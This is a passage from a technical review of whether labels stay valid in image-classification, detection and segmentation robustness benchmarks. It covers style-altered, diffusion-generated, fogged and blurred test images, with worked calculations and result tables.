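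Written words can be a much stronger cue than texture. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. "Cat" is easier to defend as the right answer here than either label of a cue-conflict image, because the question asks for the animal in the picture. But the test used a single sparse drawing, and the models might have answered "cat" more often if shown a photograph of one.

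### Drawings, renditions and rendered objects

Other benchmarks collect pictures that were never photographs, so they have no clean image to copy a label from. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, origami, toys and tattoos. The images came mainly from Flickr searches for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures with more than one label. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The drawings came from Google searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, and unsuitable results were deleted by hand. Where too few drawings remained, flipped and rotated copies were added.

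In both cases a person looked at the actual test picture, which rules out some of the errors that a copied label can introduce. But as with ImageNet's own photographs, the checkers only had to confirm the class that had been searched for, so a drawing can pass even if nobody could name its class without being told.

Classes that depend on colour are most at risk of losing their labels in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet separates red foxes from grey foxes, and it has a class for red wine, which looks the same as white wine in a black-and-white drawing. Texture-based classes are also vulnerable. Kim and colleagues selected strawberry, brain coral, honeycomb and dishrag, among others, for their texture. A drawing that includes a cheetah's spots or a honeycomb's cells may keep its label, but a bare outline of a dishrag is just a rectangle. The risk is lower in ImageNet-R because many of its renditions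 are in colour and it has fewer classes to confuse.

People's near-perfect score on greyscale photographs in Burgert and colleagues' experiment does not show that removing colour preserves labels in general, because none of the 16 categories is defined by colour. When Burgert and colleagues removed colour from medical images, networks lost much of their accuracy on most datasets, and smoothing the texture of aerial and satellite images was similarly harmful. An alteration that is harmless for "dog" or "car" may remove the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

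When a researcher renders an image from a three-dimensional model of an object, the label comes from the model. The label is therefore always true of the scene, but the image may not show what the object is. For example, a saucepan seen from directly below looks like a plain disc. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an influential image set made from 64 such objects in eight categories, pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that a boat might appear in mid-air. People still recognized the objects reasonably well at unusual angles.

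Wichmann and Geirhos also describe a study that searched for viewpoints at which networks fail. Accuracy fell from 70–80% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to below 20% for most networks. They find the published examples effortless to recognise, which suggests that the labels hold. But a search for difficult views could also turn up some that show too little of the object to identify it, and a few published examples cannot rule this out.

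### People on distorted shapes and colours

van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, tested people on finer classes: seven kinds of primate from ImageNet, including gorillas, gibbons and spider monkeys. The 65 participants first studied 15 labelled photographs of each kind. They then classified new photographs at their own pace. Some had a whirl effect that twists the picture around its centre, at one of three strengths, and others had a strong red, green or blue tint. Three networks trained on the same labelled photographs, having already learned from ImageNet.

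| | People (median) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.7% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Whirl, 50% | 81.0% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Whirl, 150% | 76.2% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 61.9% |
| Whirl, 250% | 61.9% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Colour tint | 81.0% | 38.1% | 52.4% | 23.8% |

After correcting for guessing among seven classes, people recognised about 83% of the unaltered pictures and 56% of the most strongly whirled ones. A typical participant therefore cannot recover many of the labels at the strongest whirl, even without a time limit. The tint hardly lowers people's accuracy, so the networks' steep losses on tinted pictures reflect weaknesses in the networks rather than a loss of the information needed to identify the label.

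The figures are coarse because each row rests on only 21 pictures. One picture changes a score by almost five percentage points, the entire difference between people's scores on unaltered and tinted photographs. Each row also uses different photographs, some of which may have been harder to begin with.

Van Dyck and Gruber did not include a texture condition. Burgert and colleagues' smoothing test provides one only for broad categories, so it does not show whether people could tell a cheetah from a leopard without the spots. *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (Crowder and Malik, 2022) reports that people still recognise small pictures after heavy shuffling of blocks and pixels. But the only two participants were the researchers themselves, and they saw the same few pictures repeatedly.

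When van Dyck and Gruber tested the networks that had no extra training on primates, some of the wrong labels fit the alteration. The networks labelled whirled monkeys "snail" or "coil", and green-tinted ones "cucumber".

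## Images generated or edited by diffusion models

Neural style transfer repaints an object already in the picture, whereas a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion can redraw the object itself and may turn it into a different object or leave it out. Researchers who build benchmarks with these models take each label from the text prompt or the photograph they edited, so the label may not match the resulting image.

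### How a diffusion model makes or edits a picture

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and having a network estimate that noise. A noisy version of the photograph x₀ is

xₜ = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, and repeats this many times. A text prompt steers the process. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference.

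The early denoising steps determine the layout, because only large shapes can show through heavy noise, and the later steps fill in detail. Researchers can edit a real photograph by adding some noise and then removing it under new guidance. They can also find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph, then start from that noise with a changed caption.

An image generated this way may not contain the requested object, because the prompt only makes some images more likely than others. When a prompt includes both an object and an unusual setting, the image may show the setting without the object. A class name can also refer to different things in the generator's training data than in ImageNet. Either problem can produce an out-of-class image, which is one that does not show its intended class. Some out-of-class images are unreadable, while others clearly show something else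 and are therefore answer-changing items.

### Generating pictures from a prompt

The simplest method is to prompt the model with a class name and a setting. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and used the named object as the label. CLIP classified 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures correctly, so most of them must have contained something recognisable as the requested object.

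A test can be unfair even when its labels are correct. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of a plate in the grass, and a ResNet-50 classified only 2% of them correctly. The plates in ImageNet usually hold food, while nearly all the generated ones were empty. The label "plate" was still correct, but a reader who saw only the score would have attributed the errors to the grass.

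Vendrow and colleagues therefore used textual inversion to teach the generator a new "word" for each ImageNet class. This method adjusts the numbers that represent the word, without changing the generator, until prompts containing it fit the class's training photographs. With the new word for "plate", accuracy was 90% on ordinary generated plates, 75% on plates in the grass, and 6% on empty plates. Photographs of real plates confirmed that emptiness was the main problem.

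To remove failed pictures, Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched two captions, one naming the class and one naming the change. They set the threshold for the class caption at the 20th percentile of the scores of real ImageNet photographs, so this test would also reject about a fifth of the real photographs.

The share of generated pictures that passed both tests depended on the change:

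| Prompt asks for the object | Share of pictures that passed |
|---|---|
| With no change | 92.6% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| As embroidery | 33.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

Some rejected pictures still show the right class, since a picture of a dog fails if the prompt asks for rain and the picture has none, and CLIP can also misjudge a valid picture. Vendrow and colleagues then scored a model only on classes with at least five remaining pictures, so the score leaves out the combinations of class and condition that the generator or CLIP handled worst.

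They also had crowd workers pick out the pictures that showed a given class, assigning five workers to each grid of 48. The workers picked the generated pictures more often than pictures from a web search, and filtering raised the rate further. This is evidence that the filter removes bad pictures, but it does not show how many good ones it also removed.

### Editing real photographs

Researchers who edit a photograph can compare the result with the original and can leave the object unchanged. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used masks that mark the animal's pixels in each photograph. At every denoising step, their software pastes the original animal back in with a matching amount of noise, so the generator redraws only the surroundings. They applied 11 edits to each of 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes.

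A control that added noise to the images and removed it, without requesting any edit, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. Making the background more complex lowered it by 13.4 points, so damage from the generator explains little of that drop.

Keeping the animal's pixels reliably preserves the label only while the animal stays large. One edit shrinks it to 5% of the picture, and ResNet-50 then loses 21.3 points. Li and colleagues judged that they could still recognise a picture edited this way. But 5% of a 224×224 picture is about 2,500 pixels, or a 50×50 square, which may be enough to recognise a dog but not its breed. Another edit adds a background designed to make a classifier fail, and ResNet-50 loses 29.9 points. Such a background could resemble another class, which would give the picture two defensible labels.

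*LANCE* (Prabhu et al., 2023) edits photographs by changing their captions instead of using masks. One model writes a caption, and a language model changes one part of it, such as the background, an adjective or an accompanying object. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to match the new caption. LANCE discards caption edits that are too close in meaning to the label, and images whose change does not match the change in the caption.

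Some edits still change the correct label. In a photograph labelled "space bar", changing "typewriter" to "stapler" leaves the words "space bar" unaltered, but a stapler has no space bar. When 15 people judged 50 edited pictures, they found the original label still plausible for 95% of them on average.

The remaining 5% is large compared with the effect that Prabhu and colleagues measured. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the original photographs to 74.0% on the edited ones. If 5% of the edited pictures had lost their label and ResNet-50 missed all of them, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 74.0 ÷ 0.95, or 77.9%, and the drop would be 2 points instead of 6. The true effect of the faulty labels is uncertain because the human check covered so few pictures, but even a low error rate can account for most of a small drop. The generator's own flaws cannot explain the drop, since ResNet-50's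 accuracy stayed at 79.9% when the photographs were redrawn from unchanged captions.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares its generated test sets with LANCE and applies changes cumulatively over several rounds. The first round changes the object's appearance, its setting or the objects that appear with it, and each later round adds another distinct element to distract from the object. Accuracy falls with each round for all the classifiers tested. Each new element may also lead the generator to cover, shrink or omit the object, so a human would have to check the images at each round to separate the effect of distraction from that of a hidden, shrunken or missing object.

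Newer image editors accept instructions about what to leave unchanged. *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, instructs an editor to make one specified change and keep everything else, including the background, lighting and camera angle. The change is meant to make a different caption correct, so the risk is a second, unintended change. After verification, the rate of unintended changes was 0.67%. This rate is not comparable with LANCE's 5%, because LANCE checked only whether the label was still plausible.

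### A slider for snow

The methods above, like earlier work on text-guided corruptions, mostly either apply a change or leave it out. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, ICCV 2025) instead increases the change gradually. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, called shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm).

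Dünkel and colleagues start with a learned word for each class, as in Dataset Interfaces. They then train an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights, to capture the difference between, say, "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". The generator runs with the weights

θ* = θ + s × θ(adapter),

where θ stands for its original weights and s for the slider setting. At s = 0 the picture is unaltered, and the five levels run from 0.5 to 2.5. Each combination of class and shift has its own adapter, which makes 1,400 in total.

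All six versions of a picture start from the same random noise. The adapter is turned on only after the first 25 of the 100 denoising steps, during which the layout forms. A fox should therefore keep its position and outline while the snow builds up around it. Using the adapter from the first step could change the whole scene.

The slider setting, like an ImageNet-C severity level, does not directly measure what people see. When people checked the pictures, the intended shift was clearly visible in only 24% of them at s = 1 and in 84% at s = 2.5. Raising the slider by one level increased CLIP's score for the shift in 73% of cases.

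### How often the class disappears

Dünkel and colleagues labelled pictures for two of the shifts, snow and cartoon style, to find out how often the adapters destroy the class. They generated 4,000 pictures at each setting and dropped every series whose unaltered picture matched its class name poorly or was misclassified. This left 2,966 pictures per setting.

They accepted the easy pictures without a human check. A picture counted as easy if DINOv2 and at least one of three other classifiers got it right and it matched its class name well. Two people then looked at each of the remaining pictures, about 2,700 in all, and chose one of three labels:

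- "Class" meant that they could clearly recognise the class.
- "Partly class" meant that some features fitted but important ones were missing, as in a ladybird without black dots.
- "Not class" meant that the picture clearly did not show the class, as with a saxophone that nobody could recognise as one.

A single vote for "not class" made a picture out-of-class. Otherwise, a single vote for "class" made it valid. The published counts give the following shares:

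| Slider setting | Pictures checked by people | Confirmed as the class | Share of all 2,966 pictures not clearly showing the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 26 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 153 | 93 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 487 | 261 | 7.6% |
| 2.0 | 823 | 355 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 1,237 | 381 | 28.9% |

The last column combines "partly class" with "not class", so the share of images entirely outside the class is lower than the column shows. Label failures still grow much faster than the slider setting. A benchmark that used the strongest setting without checking its images would contain many doubtful labels. At the two mildest settings, checking would make little difference.

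These counts probably understate the problem for closely related classes because the annotators knew which class to look for, as with ImageNet-Sketch. The 100 classes include both the whippet and the Italian greyhound, and an annotator who sees a snow-covered dog under the heading "whippet" may accept it without being able to rule out an Italian greyhound.

A picture can keep its class and still gain a second valid label. Many classifiers fail abruptly on cartoon pictures at s = 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be predicting "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. That label describes the style instead of the animal, but it is not obviously wrong.

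### Filtering with four tests instead of one

The benchmark's 420,000 generated pictures would have taken too long to check by hand, so Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter from four similarity scores. Two scores compare the picture with captions, such as "A picture of a fox" and "A picture of a fox in heavy snow". The other two compare it with its unaltered version, one using CLIP's image features and the other DINOv2's. The filter removes a picture when at least two of the four scores fall below their thresholds.

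The comparison with the unaltered picture helps because CLIP can be poor at matching an unusual picture with a class name. A picture of a fox in a blizzard may be a weak match for "fox" but still resemble the picture of the same fox without snow. None of the four tests uses a model trained on ImageNet labels, which reduces the risk of removing the pictures that are difficult for ImageNet classifiers.

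Dünkel and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses only CLIP's text similarity:

| Filter | Out-of-class images caught | Valid images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text similarity alone | 90% | 36% |
| Four tests, two must fire | 88% | 12% |

The two filters catch almost the same share of bad pictures, but the four-test filter wrongly removes only a third as many good ones.

The four tests are not fully independent. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that the test alone would catch more than 90% of the out-of-class images. If each test misses fewer than 10%, at most 13% can get past three or more tests. The combined filter misses 12%, which is close to that limit, so the tests must largely miss the same images. The thresholds and error rates also seem to come from the same labelled images, which show only snow and cartoons, so the filter may do worse on sculptures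 or fog.

### Two opposite errors

Leaving out-of-class images in the benchmark makes classifiers look less robust than they are, because a classifier is marked wrong for not predicting "fox" when the image contains no fox. A strict filter makes classifiers look more robust than they are, because it tends to delete valid images in which the fox is hard to see and keep the easy ones.

The example below shows the size of both effects for 1,000 pictures at a strong setting. The filters' error rates are real, but the other numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that 600 pictures are valid and easy, 200 are valid but hard, and 200 are out-of-class. A classifier gives the benchmark's label to 95% of the easy pictures, 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the out-of-class ones, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 91%. The CLIP filter deletes 75% of the hard valid pictures, and the four-test filter deletes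 30%.

| Pictures scored | Valid | Out-of-class | Measured accuracy | Drop from 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 66.0% | 25.0 points |
| After the CLIP text filter | 512 | 20 | 86.4% | 4.6 points |
| After the four-test filter | 704 | 24 | 81.5% | 9.5 points |
| Valid pictures only | 800 | 0 | 81.3% | 9.8 points |

Without a filter, the measured drop is more than twice the true drop, and the CLIP filter halves it. The four-test filter gives a result close to the true drop, partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

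Dünkel and colleagues found the same order when they tested a ResNet-50 on their labelled pictures. Its accuracy was much lower on the unfiltered set than on the human-checked one. The CLIP filter understated the drop in accuracy, while the four-test filter gave a drop similar to that on the human-checked pictures.

A 12% error rate doesn't rule out heavy losses among the hard pictures. The labelled set contains 16,175 valid pictures, and 12% of them is about 1,940. Only 1,116 valid pictures were hard enough to go to the annotators. If the error rate refers to the whole labelled set, the filter could have deleted all 1,116 and still had a 12% error rate. The similar accuracy drops suggest that it kept many of them, at least for snow and cartoons.

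The final benchmark keeps a series only if all six of its pictures pass, which leaves 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures, or 46%. Every level then contains the same scenes, as in ImageNet-C. But this rule also removes a whole series if its strongest version loses the class, even when the milder versions pass, so the benchmark favours scenes that the slider damages little.

People checked 300 random pictures from the final set and found three (1%) out-of-class. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 3%. The sample has only about 50 pictures per setting, too few to show whether the failures cluster at the strongest setting.

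On the filtered images, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 91% at s = 0 to 72% at s = 2.5, while a large DINOv2 model's accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. If the true share of out-of-class images is close to 1%, they can explain only a small part of ResNet-50's 19-point drop.

### Choosing pictures because classifiers fail on them

Zhang and colleagues found their generated pictures too easy for CLIP, so they kept only those that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. After human checks, the published benchmark contained 4,835 pictures.

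Selecting the pictures that a classifier gets wrong concentrates label failures here too, as it does in ImageNet-Hard. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 generated pictures are out-of-class, and that a classifier's answer differs from the intended label for 190 of them. If it also misclassifies 4% of the 9,800 valid pictures, that adds 392 real mistakes. Its overall accuracy is then 94%, much like CLIP's on the ImageNet-D pool. A test set made of the 582 pictures counted as wrong would include the 190 out-of-class ones, raising the share of bad labels from 2% to 33%.

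Requiring four classifiers to fail probably increases the share of wrong labels further. Good classifiers will usually all reject a wrong label, but they make different mistakes on valid images. If all four predict something other than the label for 180 out-of-class images and 150 valid ones, more than half of the selected images have wrong labels.

The accuracy of the labels then depends on the human check. Graduate students first reviewed the pictures, and then ten crowd workers assessed each picture in a sample. Zhang and colleagues included pictures with known answers and repeated some pictures, and discarded the responses of workers who failed these tests. They report 91.09% agreement but not the share of pictures the students rejected, which would have shown how many badly labeled pictures had been selected.

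The questions were also lenient. Workers saw the class name and were asked whether they could recognise that object in the picture and whether the object shown could be used as one. A "yes" to either question was enough to accept the label. This rule makes sense for objects made of unusual materials, but an object can be usable as a chair without being one. If the 91% is the share of answers that accepted the label, up to 9% of the pictures may be doubtful.

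Zhang and colleagues argue that the selected pictures reveal shared weaknesses, because models that were not used to select them also do badly on them. One such model, a version of CLIP, scored 21.9%. But a wrong label would lower any model's score, so these low scores cannot show that the pictures are correctly labeled.

As a control, the ImageNet-D paper applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no generated backgrounds or materials, and the same version of CLIP scored 11.1% on them. Selection alone can therefore produce a drop as large as ImageNet-D's, so comparing the benchmark with the full ImageNet test set does not show how much the strange backgrounds lower accuracy. The selected photographs probably also include many label errors inherited from ImageNet.

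The scores of vision-language models on ImageNet-D need a further correction for guessing. MiniGPT-4 scored 72.0% when choosing between two answers, the label and the wrong class that CLIP ranked most likely. With the correction, it recognised about 44% of the objects.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) selects pairs of object and background classes instead of individual pictures. It searches for a background class that makes a given object class hard to recognise, then tests the pair on photographs that no model saw during the selection. A bad picture therefore cannot enter the test set just because classifiers failed on it. As a control, the study pastes each object back over its own surroundings to measure how much the cutting and pasting lowers accuracy. A pairing could still be hard because the new background camouflages the object, and only human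 viewers could tell whether the label still applied.

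## Object detection and segmentation under corruption

The benchmarks described so far give each image a single label. Object detection and segmentation labels also record where things are, so an alteration can make them wrong in more ways. In object detection, the label is a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car", and the model has to find them all. In semantic segmentation, every pixel has a class, such as road, sky or person. Instance segmentation labels outline each object separately.

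Intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, measures how well a predicted box or region matches the labelled one. If one 10 by 10 pixel box lies two pixels to the right of another, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 67%. Segmentation studies compute each class's IoU over all test pixels, then average across classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

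Average precision (AP) is calculated from a detector's boxes, ranked by confidence. Each box that finds a new object contributes the share of boxes that are correct up to that point, and AP is the average of these shares over all labelled objects, counting 0 for any the detector misses. Suppose there are four labelled people, and the detector's first, second and fourth boxes each find a different person but its third is wrong. The shares are 100%, 100%, 75% and 0%, so the AP is 69%. If fog completely hides one of the four people but the label is kept, a detector that finds only the visible people can score at most 75%.

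### From ImageNet-C to boxes and masks

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted ImageNet-C's code to images of any size and applied its 15 corruptions, at five severity levels each, to three detection datasets. The resulting Pascal-C and COCO-C contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C contains street scenes taken from a car. All three keep the bounding boxes of the clean images.

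The main score is the plain average of AP over the 75 combinations of corruption and level, so no reference model such as AlexNet affects the weights. Dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector:

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60% |
| COCO-C | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50% |
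| Cityscapes-C | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. This may explain its larger loss, but the datasets differ in other ways. The Pascal score is also more lenient, because a box needs an IoU of only 50% to count as correct, while the other two scores are AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%.

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested segmentation models on corrupted images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Their score follows the formula for corruption error, but uses 1 − mIoU as the error and MobileNet-V2, a small network, instead of AlexNet as the reference network. For noise, they averaged only the first three severity levels because noise hurt the models so badly. Even then, a strong version of DeepLabv3+ fell from 78.6% mIoU on clean Cityscapes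 images to 14.9% with Gaussian noise.

Dropping the levels at which models fail does not protect labels. The human experiments with noise suggest that people can still recognise most objects at level 3, at least when the object is the subject of the photograph. Most of the fall to 14.9% is therefore probably model error, though those experiments did not include images of people only a few pixels tall.

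### How a blur removes a small pedestrian

Defocus blur at level 5 of ImageNet-C averages each pixel over a disk of 317 pixels. A pedestrian 12 pixels tall and 5 wide covers only 60 pixels. If the pedestrian is 100 grey levels darker than the road behind, the blur reduces that difference to 100 × 60 ÷ 317, or 19 grey levels, even at the pedestrian's centre. A nearby pedestrian, 120 pixels tall and 50 wide, is larger than the disk and keeps the full difference in the middle.

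| Disk radius | Difference left, 12-pixel pedestrian | Difference left, 120-pixel pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels (level 1) | 93 | 100 |
| 6 pixels (level 3) | 50 | 100 |
| 10 pixels (level 5) | 19 | 100 |

At level 5 the small pedestrian becomes a faint smudge of about 25 by 32 pixels. A viewer might notice it on an empty road but could hardly tell a person from a post or a bin. If a detector reports nothing there, its answer is reasonable but counts as a miss. If it draws a box around the whole smudge and labels it a person, the IoU with the original box is 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%, and the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

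AP gives this pedestrian the same weight as the nearby one, but mIoU counts pixels, so 100 such pedestrians count as much as the nearby one. Vanished objects therefore affect detection scores much more than segmentation scores, although Kamann and Rother found that blur made segmentation models overlook distant people or mistake them for riders.

Motion blur has a similar effect. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on search-and-rescue drone photographs under nine corruptions, such as smoke, rain and low light. They state that the boxes from the clean images "stay exactly valid" because the corruptions change only appearance. But the length of their motion blur depends on the size of the frame, not the size of the people in it. At the strongest level, the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, while most people in both have boxes with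 an area between 32² and 96² pixels.

Blurring a 32-pixel-wide person sideways over 100 pixels produces a streak about 132 pixels wide with at most a third of the original contrast. A box around the streak has an IoU of 32 ÷ 132, or 24%, with the box from the clean image, well below the benchmark's 50% threshold. The clean-image box still marks where the person was, but it no longer fits the visible streak.

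### How fog hides distant cars

Fog affects distant objects most. The usual formula for the brightness of a pixel in fog is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d).

J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β is the fog's density. Fog multiplies the difference in brightness between an object and its surroundings at the same distance by t.

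Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used this formula on about 133,000 frames from a driving simulator. Each frame has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and all four share the same boxes. Visibility here means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. For a car that differs from its surroundings by 100 grey levels, the formula leaves these differences:

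| Distance | Light fog (β = 0.018) | Moderate fog (β = 0.030) | Dense fog (β = 0.060) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 64 | 47 | 22 |
| 50 m | 41 | 22 | 5 |
| 75 m | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 m | 17 | 5 | 0.2 |

An ordinary digital image stores brightness in whole grey levels, so a car 100 metres away in dense fog is practically absent from the file. FogDrive nevertheless includes bounding boxes for vehicles up to 100 metres away. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 to 100 metre range becomes "unresolvable" in dense fog.

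They also trained detectors on each fog density, which helps to separate hidden cars from the detector's own mistakes:

| AP at 50% IoU | Clear | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on clear pictures | 69.2% | 56.1% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
| Detector trained on the same fog | – | 69.3% | 71.6% | 64.7% |

In dense fog, the detector trained on clear pictures loses 42 points, and training on fog recovers all but 4.5 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from the detector's failure to use information that is still in the picture. The fog-trained detector does worse in dense fog than in moderate fog, and dense fog is where one would expect cars to start disappearing from view. Some of its correct boxes may still be guesses based on where the road is.

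FogDrive has label errors in clear air too. A vehicle gets a box only if at least five points from a simulated laser scanner hit it. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against the simulator's record and found that more than 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres had boxes, but 87.8% of all vehicles did. If a detector finds a vehicle that has no box, the detection counts as a false alarm in every version in which the vehicle is visible.

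### Why some researchers keep the boxes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of fog to videos of drones. They write that the original bounding boxes "remain valid as ground truth" at every level, without re-annotation. Average precision (AP) fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog. Training on both foggy and clear images raised AP by up to 32 points, so many drones the ordinary detector missed were still detectable.

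The researchers expected detection to degrade most for small drones. Their images are poorly suited to testing this for distant objects in real fog, because the artificial fog is thickest at the centre of the image, wherever the drone is. A small, distant drone gets no more fog than a large one at the same position in the image.

There is a practical reason to keep the box around an object that nobody can see. In the *AegisBench* tests, none of the three detectors found anyone in the darkest version of either dataset. On 300 real night photographs, they found 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator cannot tell such an empty result from one for a properly searched area with nobody in it. A rescue service therefore needs to know how many people a system will miss.

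Even at zero recall, when the detector finds none of the labelled people, the pictures may still contain traces of them. Fine-tuning on milder darkness raised recall at the darkest level by 6 to 19 percentage points, so at least some people were still detectable. Without a test of what human viewers can find in these pictures, it is unclear how many of the remaining misses a detector could avoid.

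Worst-case scores make the problem more serious. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluates 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and summarises each by its lowest score on any corruption at a given level. At level 3 the detectors' summary scores are very low, mainly because they fail almost completely on two kinds of motion blur and on fog. These corruptions can also erase small objects. The paper justifies including them on the grounds that they are realistic, and reports that its conclusions also hold for average scores.

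The benchmark also records AP separately for small, medium and large objects, and its various scores correlate strongly across models. This correlation does not show whether corruption reduces AP by a larger share for small objects, the comparison needed to look for objects that have vanished.

### When boundaries move

Some corruptions leave an object recognisable but move its edges. Elastic transformation stretches parts of the picture, and glass blur swaps nearby pixels, which makes outlines ragged. A classification label remains valid after either corruption if people can still name the object, but a box or mask copied from the clean picture may no longer line up with the object.

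If an object w pixels wide moves sideways by s pixels while its box stays put, a perfect detector's IoU with that box is

(w − s) ÷ (w + s).

A shift of three pixels has these effects on pedestrians of different sizes. The last column uses the ten thresholds over which COCO averages AP, from 50% to 95% in steps of five points.

| Width of the pedestrian | IoU after a 3-pixel shift | Thresholds passed |
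|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| 20 pixels | 74% | 5 of 10 |
| 50 pixels | 89% | 8 of 10 |
| 150 pixels | 96% | 10 of 10 |

For the narrowest pedestrian, a detector scores zero if it follows the shift perfectly and gets the full score if it reports the old position.

Kamann and Rother avoided this for one corruption, simulated lens distortion, by warping the label along with the image. DeepLabv3+'s mIoU fell only from 78.6% to 71.0%. The same method would work for elastic transformation, because the software computes where each point moves. It works less well for glass blur, which scatters the pixels of an edge to both sides and leaves no sharp boundary to label.

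Ordinary blur widens edges without moving them. With a disk of radius 10, every pixel within 10 pixels of an edge mixes colours from both sides. That includes half of the pixels in the 120 by 50 pedestrian. On a plain background, a viewer could still place the edge in the middle of the transition. But where a dark coat meets a dark hedge, or two people overlap, it may be impossible to tell which class a pixel belongs to.

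Moved boundaries seem to account for little of the total loss in the published averages. Michaelis and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, which predicts both boxes and outlines. It kept 31.1% of its clean score for boxes and 30.5% for outlines on Cityscapes-C, and 50.1% and 49.1% on COCO-C. If moved boundaries were a major cause, outline scores should fall clearly more than box scores. But these are averages over 15 corruptions, most of which leave edges in place, so they could hide a large effect from elastic transformation or glass blur.

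### Marking what annotators cannot read

Researchers who photograph actual bad weather have to label images where parts of the scene are invisible. Earlier segmentation benchmarks excluded these regions from scoring. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) instead labeled the regions where possible and marked them in a separate mask.

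*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) applied this method to 4,006 street scenes in real fog, darkness, rain and snow. Professional annotators labelled each picture in two stages. They first saw only the picture itself and left blank every pixel whose class was uncertain. Then they used a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the video the picture came from to fill gaps and correct mistakes. The pixels whose label changed between the stages form the "invalid mask". Pixels that were still unclear after the second stage don't count in the score.

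The two stages separate what is in the scene from what people can recognize in the image. The mask is probably somewhat too large, because the annotators were told to be cautious and may have left blank some pixels they would have guessed correctly. The clear photograph comes from a different drive, so it can show a kerb but not a pedestrian who was there only in the fog, and the annotators had to rely on the video for moving objects.

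ACDC has a special score that allows a model to label pixels "invalid". Inside a mask that marks unreadable pixels, both the true class and "invalid" count as correct, while outside it "invalid" is an error. For example, if 100 pixels show road and 30 of them are inside the mask, a model might label 65 of the pixels outside the mask and 10 of those inside it as road. With no false road pixels elsewhere, its IoU is 75%. If it instead labels all 30 pixels inside the mask "invalid", the score rises to 95%. If it labels all 100 "invalid", the score is only 30%, because the 70 pixels outside the mask count as errors.

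Sakaridis and colleagues calculated how much models would gain if they knew exactly which pixels the mask contains. These are the figures for DeepLabv3+, with a separate model trained for each condition:

| Condition | Ordinary mIoU | With the mask known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7% | 73.1% | 4.4 points |
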